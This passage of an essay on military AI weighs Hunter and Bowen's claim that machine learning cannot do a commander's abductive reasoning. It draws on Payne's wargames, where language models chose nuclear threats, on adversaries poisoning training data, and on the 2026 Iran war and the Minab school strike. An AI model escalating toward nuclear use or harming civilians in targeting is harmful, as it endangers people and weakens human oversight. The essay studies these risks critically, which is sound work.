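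Gemini's other large forecasting error was less damning than it looks. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might conceal preparations for a real strike, but forecast only a nuclear threat. The result was all-out war, but GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, which an accident then escalated. Gemini's forecast was therefore fairly close to its opponent's decision.

These failures give Hunter and Bowen some support, since Gemini had identified the right explanation as a possibility but then relied on the pattern. But experienced intelligence officers make the same mistake. Egypt mobilised repeatedly in 1973 without attacking, and in October Israeli military intelligence took the build-up for another exercise until it was nearly too late. Such errors are therefore poor evidence that machines lack a form of reasoning that humans have.

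Payne's experiment can't show how the models would perform in a war. They played only one another, so there is no human score to compare with theirs. They chose from a fixed list of actions and received a written account of the crisis, whereas a real staff has to assemble that account from late and contradictory reports. Payne says the models' assessments of one another emerged "organically", but when GPT-5.2 described Gemini as erratic, it referred to a "leadership profile" that was apparently part of the briefing. The models were trained on a great deal of writing about nuclear strategy, and the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its choice. Payne acknowledges that he couldn't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios, because the deadlines came with particular scenarios.

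### Objections to the charge

Calling a belief "kitsch" doesn't show that it is false. People who believe in AI commanders because the idea is thrilling may still be right that AI commanders will arrive. Hunter and Bowen offer a separate argument against that belief, so they can fairly use "kitsch" to explain why people hold it, but their case still depends on the argument about inference.

People can also confuse the claim that machines cannot command with the claim that they should not. Hill and Gerras (2024) attack the first claim in a three-part series on AI for War Room, the US Army War College's online journal. They say that American policy on "keeping a human in the loop" depends on a belief in the indispensable superiority of human intuition, which they call "a dangerous assumption". They argue that developers should treat that supposed advantage as a mark to beat. Yet they also want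 arms control for the powerful military AI they consider inevitable. So a person can accept that machines may one day out-think generals and still want firm limits on what those machines may do.

Hill and Gerras's argument doesn't refute Hunter and Bowen. In War Room, Hill and Gerras observe that the mind is "made of meat", not magic, and infer that sufficiently advanced technology could rival it. That is a reasonable assumption for a research programme, but it concerns machines that someone might build one day, while Hunter and Bowen's case is about machine learning. Hill and Gerras do show the risk of keeping people in charge only because machines lack some ability, since that reason disappears once machines acquire it. A policy based on who should answer for a killing would still stand.

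The charge of kitsch can also be made against critics of AI-run warfare. The picture of a general who sees through the fog at a glance is flattering, and it has many admirers in military history. Shaheer Ahmad comes close to it in his 2026 restatement of Hunter and Bowen's case, written for The Forge, the Australian defence department's professional education site. Ahmad cites their article for the point that today's AI reasons inductively, and argues that war needs abductive logic because it pits two political wills against each other in circumstances nobody can predict. He accepts that algorithms suit radars and missile guidance, but he also writes that when screens flicker and communications fail, "the commander's intuition and troops' morale determine the battlefield outcomes". This is a stirring picture, but it leaves out awkward factors such as ammunition, numbers and luck.

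Ahmad's main example is the 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan. He says both sides departed from their established patterns, which made it hard to judge how much risk either would take. The example illustrates well how unreliable precedent can be, but it doesn't show that people read the crisis better than a machine would have, and Ahmad doesn't compare the two.

The most serious objection is that how a system is trained may not determine how it reasons. Training a language model is inductive, because a procedure adjusts the model until it predicts the examples well. But in much of the text it has to predict, people such as detectives, doctors and historians explain surprising facts, and one way to predict an explanation is to learn to produce one. Similarly, natural selection had no foresight and kept whatever had worked in past environments, yet it produced brains capable of abduction.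 Erik Larson's point that nobody knows how to program abduction is also weaker than it sounds, since nobody knew how to write down a Go master's judgement either, and AlphaGo acquired something equivalent through training.

A broader argument would avoid this objection. The essay on the DARPA program also discusses the computer scientist J. Mark Bishop, who holds that no computation can amount to understanding. Bishop relies on John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook so well that his written replies convince Chinese speakers, though he understands none of them. The essay neither endorses nor rejects Bishop's view. Even if he is right, the man's replies are still correct, and a machine's plans could likewise defeat an army without the machine understanding them.

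Hunter and Bowen's strongest remaining defence is that a model can reproduce the kinds of explanation people have already written down but can't invent new ones. But commanders mostly reuse old explanations too. An enemy might leave a bridge standing because a demolition charge failed, its rearguard was stranded, it planned to counter-attack, or it had set a trap. These are all familiar reasons, and a language model could list them as readily as a staff officer. The model would be at the clearest disadvantage when the true reason was one that nobody had recorded before, and Payne's games did not measure how well machines or people do in such cases.

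## What can go wrong when armed forces plan for such a war

In the abstract of *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, Hunter and Bowen call the optimists' predictions "dangerously wrong". Armed forces buy weapons, train officers and write plans years before they fight, so a false picture of the next war can do harm even if no one ever builds a machine commander.

The topics of Bowen and Hunter's May 2025 interview with Angry Planet are the best guide to the harms they have in mind. They include targeting, the enemy's "vote", killing more without winning more, and the American military as a "glass tank". These are headings rather than arguments. Other writers, above all Jon Lindsay, have explained in more detail how such mistakes could lead to lost wars and dead civilians.

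The list doesn't name the military uses of AI that Hunter and Bowen accept. Their argument would most easily allow jobs where each new case closely resembles thousands of earlier ones, such as predicting when an aircraft engine will need repair.

### Forces built for a short war

A "glass tank" is presumably a force that hits hard but breaks easily. A country could end up with one if its leaders believed that faster decisions bring quick victories. They would spend on sensors, software and a few expensive weapons, and would see little reason to pay for spare crews, large stocks of ammunition or factories that could replace losses. If the enemy was still fighting six months later, the country would run out of weapons while it still had targets to hit.

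An enemy can refuse to fight a short war, and Lindsay explains why automation might encourage it to. He sees war partly as a test of how much each side will suffer for what it wants. A state that sends machines doesn't show how much it would endure, and its opponent may suspect that it is afraid of losing soldiers. The opponent can find out by attacking civilians, fighting where the machines are absent, or prolonging the war until the losses mount. Lindsay sees some evidence of this in responses to American drone campaigns. He fears that automation will let armies win battles at less risk to their own soldiers but make wars longer and worse for civilians.

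This mechanism probably matters most when a rich country fights far from home. Ukraine and Russia both use drones on a huge scale, but each has lost so many people that neither can doubt the other's willingness to suffer.

Institutions can also sustain a bad forecast. Lindsay recalls David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in 1985 from a panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for an automated shield against ballistic missiles. People told Parnas they knew nobody could build the software, but wanted the project to continue because it might fund some good research. Parnas also compared artificial intelligence to artificial flowers, which look real only from a distance, a comparison Hunter and Bowen could have used in their charge of kitsch.

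### Counting targets

Goals in war are ambiguous and keep changing, so armed forces tend to measure their own performance instead, as Lindsay observes. Targets destroyed are easy to count, and software that finds targets faster makes the count go up. A rising count can make a commander look successful to politicians and to himself even when the enemy is no closer to giving in. American commanders made this mistake with body counts in Vietnam.

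Such a count leaves out the strategic harm that lawful strikes can do, as Summers (2026) explains in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike could comply with international law, and a policy adviser considers whether to carry it out at all. A lawful strike can still anger a country whose support a peace settlement will need, divide a coalition, or lead local people to stop giving an army intelligence. The policy adviser has no fixed rule for deciding whether to strike, and producing lists of lawful targets faster doesn't help with that decision.

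Counting destroyed targets can make sense, since an army that destroys artillery faster than the enemy can replace it may well win a war of attrition. But its leaders also need an explanation of how the destruction will make the enemy stop fighting, which the targeting software doesn't provide.

### An enemy who studies the software

Once a force relies on AI, its enemy has a reason to attack the data. Lindsay expects adversaries to corrupt the data the systems learn from and to move the fighting towards situations the systems were not trained for. Adversaries may also do things, such as attacking new kinds of target, that leave the software's owners unsure what they want it to do.

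Parnas described part of this problem in 1985. Designers of a missile shield had to make assumptions about enemy weapons and decoys, and the enemy could change some of those on the day of battle. In Vietnam, programmers corrected military software in the field and left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. Parnas pointed out that a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such corrections.

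Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also warn of "algorithmic monoculture". If allied headquarters all use the same model, a deception that fools one will probably fool the rest, and nobody will read the evidence differently enough to object. Human staffs share blind spots too, especially if their officers attended the same staff college, but they are unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at the same time.

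The faster the force can change its software, the less an enemy can gain from these weaknesses. A three-year war gives programmers many chances to fix them, so the danger is greatest in the short, fast war that the optimists expect.

### Advice that becomes a decision

If choosing a target is a command decision, software that chooses one does part of the commander's job, whoever gives final approval. Hunter and Bowen's interview also covered Israel's war in Gaza. According to Angry Planet, products from Microsoft and OpenAI have helped the Israeli military sort data, translate Arabic and pick targets, although the translations aren't perfect. A mistranslated phone call could put the wrong person on a target list, and an officer who reads only the translation would be unlikely to notice.

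Automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated recommendations even when they are demonstrably wrong, makes this worse. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people in high-stakes settings accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when these were wrong. At those rates, human reviewers would catch only two to four of every ten bad recommendations. The rate in a particular headquarters will depend on its training and workload, but keeping a human in the loop is clearly a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

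Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor* describes Svod, a Russian command system introduced partly because officers were failing to make timely decisions in individual engagements. Such a system may solve that problem, but it may also lead hurried officers to trust it too much.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that commanders develop judgement by exercising it, so an officer who spends years approving a machine's recommendations may never acquire it. Defence Connect's *From aye, aye to AI* applies this to military doctrine. Officers who work out a decision from doctrine have to reconstruct the circumstances. If a language model gives them only a yes or no, the danger is that "the human ratifies a decision they never had to understand".

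There is little direct evidence for this forecast because the careers it concerns have barely begun. Airlines have a similar worry about pilots who rarely fly by hand. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose that commanders write down their reasoning, that colleagues routinely challenge it, and that headquarters keep the ability to work without the software. These remedies would be useful even if the forecast proved too gloomy.

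### The war on Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Summers writes that Palantir's Maven Smart System, which ran Anthropic's language model Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Arquilla puts the average for the opening weeks at around 500 a day, and says the US Air Force eventually wants AI to make 1,000 an hour possible.

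Arquilla calculates that 500 targets a day leaves just under three minutes to consider each one, and 1,000 an hour would leave less than four seconds. Those figures assume that people consider one target at a time. If 20 teams worked in parallel around the clock, each would have nearly an hour per target at the first rate and about 72 seconds at the second. Planners may also have prepared many of the targets before the war. The hours people spend checking each strike would be a better measure of haste, but they can't be calculated from the daily total.

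On the first day, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, next to a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Arquilla says the strike killed 150 people, including 120 children. By his account, the targeting data predated the school, which had opened a decade earlier, and none of the people in the loop checked recent satellite images. He calls it a "man-machine failure" and blames the Air Force's obsession with a high tempo.

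Other press reports, citing American officials, blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

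Outdated data can lead to deadly mistakes even when no AI is involved. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have exposed the error still listed the embassy at its former address. AI can lead a force to act on bad records more often. If one record in 1,000 is dangerously out of date, a force that strikes 50 targets a day will act on such a record about every 20 days, and a force that strikes 500 will do so every other day unless it also does ten times as much checking.

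If Arquilla's account is right, Minab supports the warning about handing over judgement better than it supports Hunter and Bowen's theory of inference. To save the school, someone needed to look at a recent photograph, not come up with a brilliant hypothesis, and a simple program could have flagged the age of the record.

#### What the bombing achieved

Arquilla's judgment that AI-aided bombing failed to make Tehran submit carries some weight because he is enthusiastic about several other military uses of AI. He says Air Force generals and Pentagon officials have told him they hope AI will finally make strategic bombing decisive.

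The failure fits the warning that killing more doesn't mean winning more, but Arquilla's own historical examples make it hard to blame AI. He lists the American bombing of North Korea, North Vietnam and Iraq, none of which won a war, and people chose those targets without modern AI. On this evidence, AI sped up a strategy that rarely works, without making it succeed.

Krugman and Scharre offer other explanations. In *The Putinization of the American Military*, Krugman calls Iran the closest the United States has come to outright military defeat, and blames the "poseurs and yes-men" in charge. Scharre (2026) emphasises cheap drones and the spread of AI, which let smaller states strike back at American rear areas. That supports Hunter and Bowen's point that the enemy also shapes the course of a war, although in Scharre's account new technology has made the enemy better able to do so.

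Studying one war can't separate these causes, because nobody can rerun it with the same leaders and the same Iranian drones but without Maven. Important facts are also secret. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) discuss what they call America's first full-scale AI war, and the podcast's introduction includes the questions of which military decisions the Pentagon is automating and how well the AI performs. The war also didn't test a machine commander, because people chose its aims and approved the strikes, so even a clear American victory wouldn't have refuted Hunter and Bowen's central claim.

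### The danger of adopting too little

A force that avoids AI because of these warnings could lose to one that doesn't. Saltini (2023), in *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, quotes the view that militaries with AI "will doubtless gain significant advantages on the battlefield" even if the AI's decisions are no better than a human's. The advantages would come from wider surveillance, better manoeuvre and a shorter decision cycle. She also quotes Britain's Ministry of Defence, which considers it imperative not to cede a vital advantage to adversaries.

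"Doubtless" is too strong, since a fast mistake can do more harm than the saved time does good. Still, Arquilla gives good examples despite his verdict on Iran. Ukraine has many more drones than trained operators, so one person may guide several drones to the battle area and identify targets before AI takes over for the final attack. The AI can also finish an attack when Russian jamming cuts the radio link. If Ukraine's army refused this help, it would lose drones and probably ground. Arquilla adds that in a 2019 wargame at Fort Benning, a small defending force that used only AI to manage its reconnaissance beat a much larger attacking force that used people.

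Armies also have a reason to automate their headquarters, because a large staff in one place is an easy target. *Military Strategy Magazine* discusses the need to spread out command posts so that more survive, and the case for reorganising army staffs around AI. *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph by Pfaff (2026), cites a report that the fire support element of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used AI to do with 20 people what had taken significantly more during the Iraq War.

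Most of these examples concern tactics or staff work. Lindsay expects AI to work best in less glamorous areas, such as logistics, administration, medicine and other military work that resembles civilian business, where routines are stable and records are plentiful. Arquilla says the Air Force already does well with AI in maintenance and supply. A country could adopt all of this without believing in an AI general. But Lindsay warns that it would need more skilled people, because someone has to obtain the data, repair the systems and decide what to predict.

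### Adapting instead of hurrying

Pfaff's monograph offers the most developed alternative to the pursuit of speed. He argues that a force gains its advantage by adapting faster than the enemy, which is different from deciding faster. He therefore wants armies to judge the whole system of people, software and data by how well it fits the battlefield. He proposes measuring whether the system makes the situation easier to understand, whether it helps people form plausible hypotheses, and whether feedback improves their decisions over time.

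In his opening example, software detects that a group of armoured vehicles has spread out too widely for a defence but too irregularly for an attack. Soldiers suspect that the vehicles are a feint or are protecting something valuable nearby, such as air defences. They tell the software to search for radio signals and supply movements that would fit either explanation. It also looks for precedents without being told to, and revises its assessment as new reports come in.

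Pfaff says AI is particularly valuable for this kind of reasoning, which he calls abductive. Hunter and Bowen could accept most of the example, because the soldiers think of the explanations while the software finds the anomaly and gathers evidence. They would object to Pfaff also giving machines the job of "generating candidate explanations". Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf (2026), Pfaff's colleagues at the U.S. Army War College, are closer to Hunter and Bowen on command. Drawing on numerous wargames, they conclude that AI is excellent at processing data and speeding up staff work but cannot master the art of command and may rush people into bad decisions.

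Pfaff also explains why a good track record isn't enough reason to trust the software. A person can check whether it has correctly identified a tank, but nobody can know beforehand whether its plan will work. Even the result may not show whether the plan was sound, because luck can make a good plan fail or a bad one succeed. He proposes making the software's uncertainty visible and having people keep questioning it. At Minab, that could have meant showing the officer who approved the strike that the record was more than ten years old.
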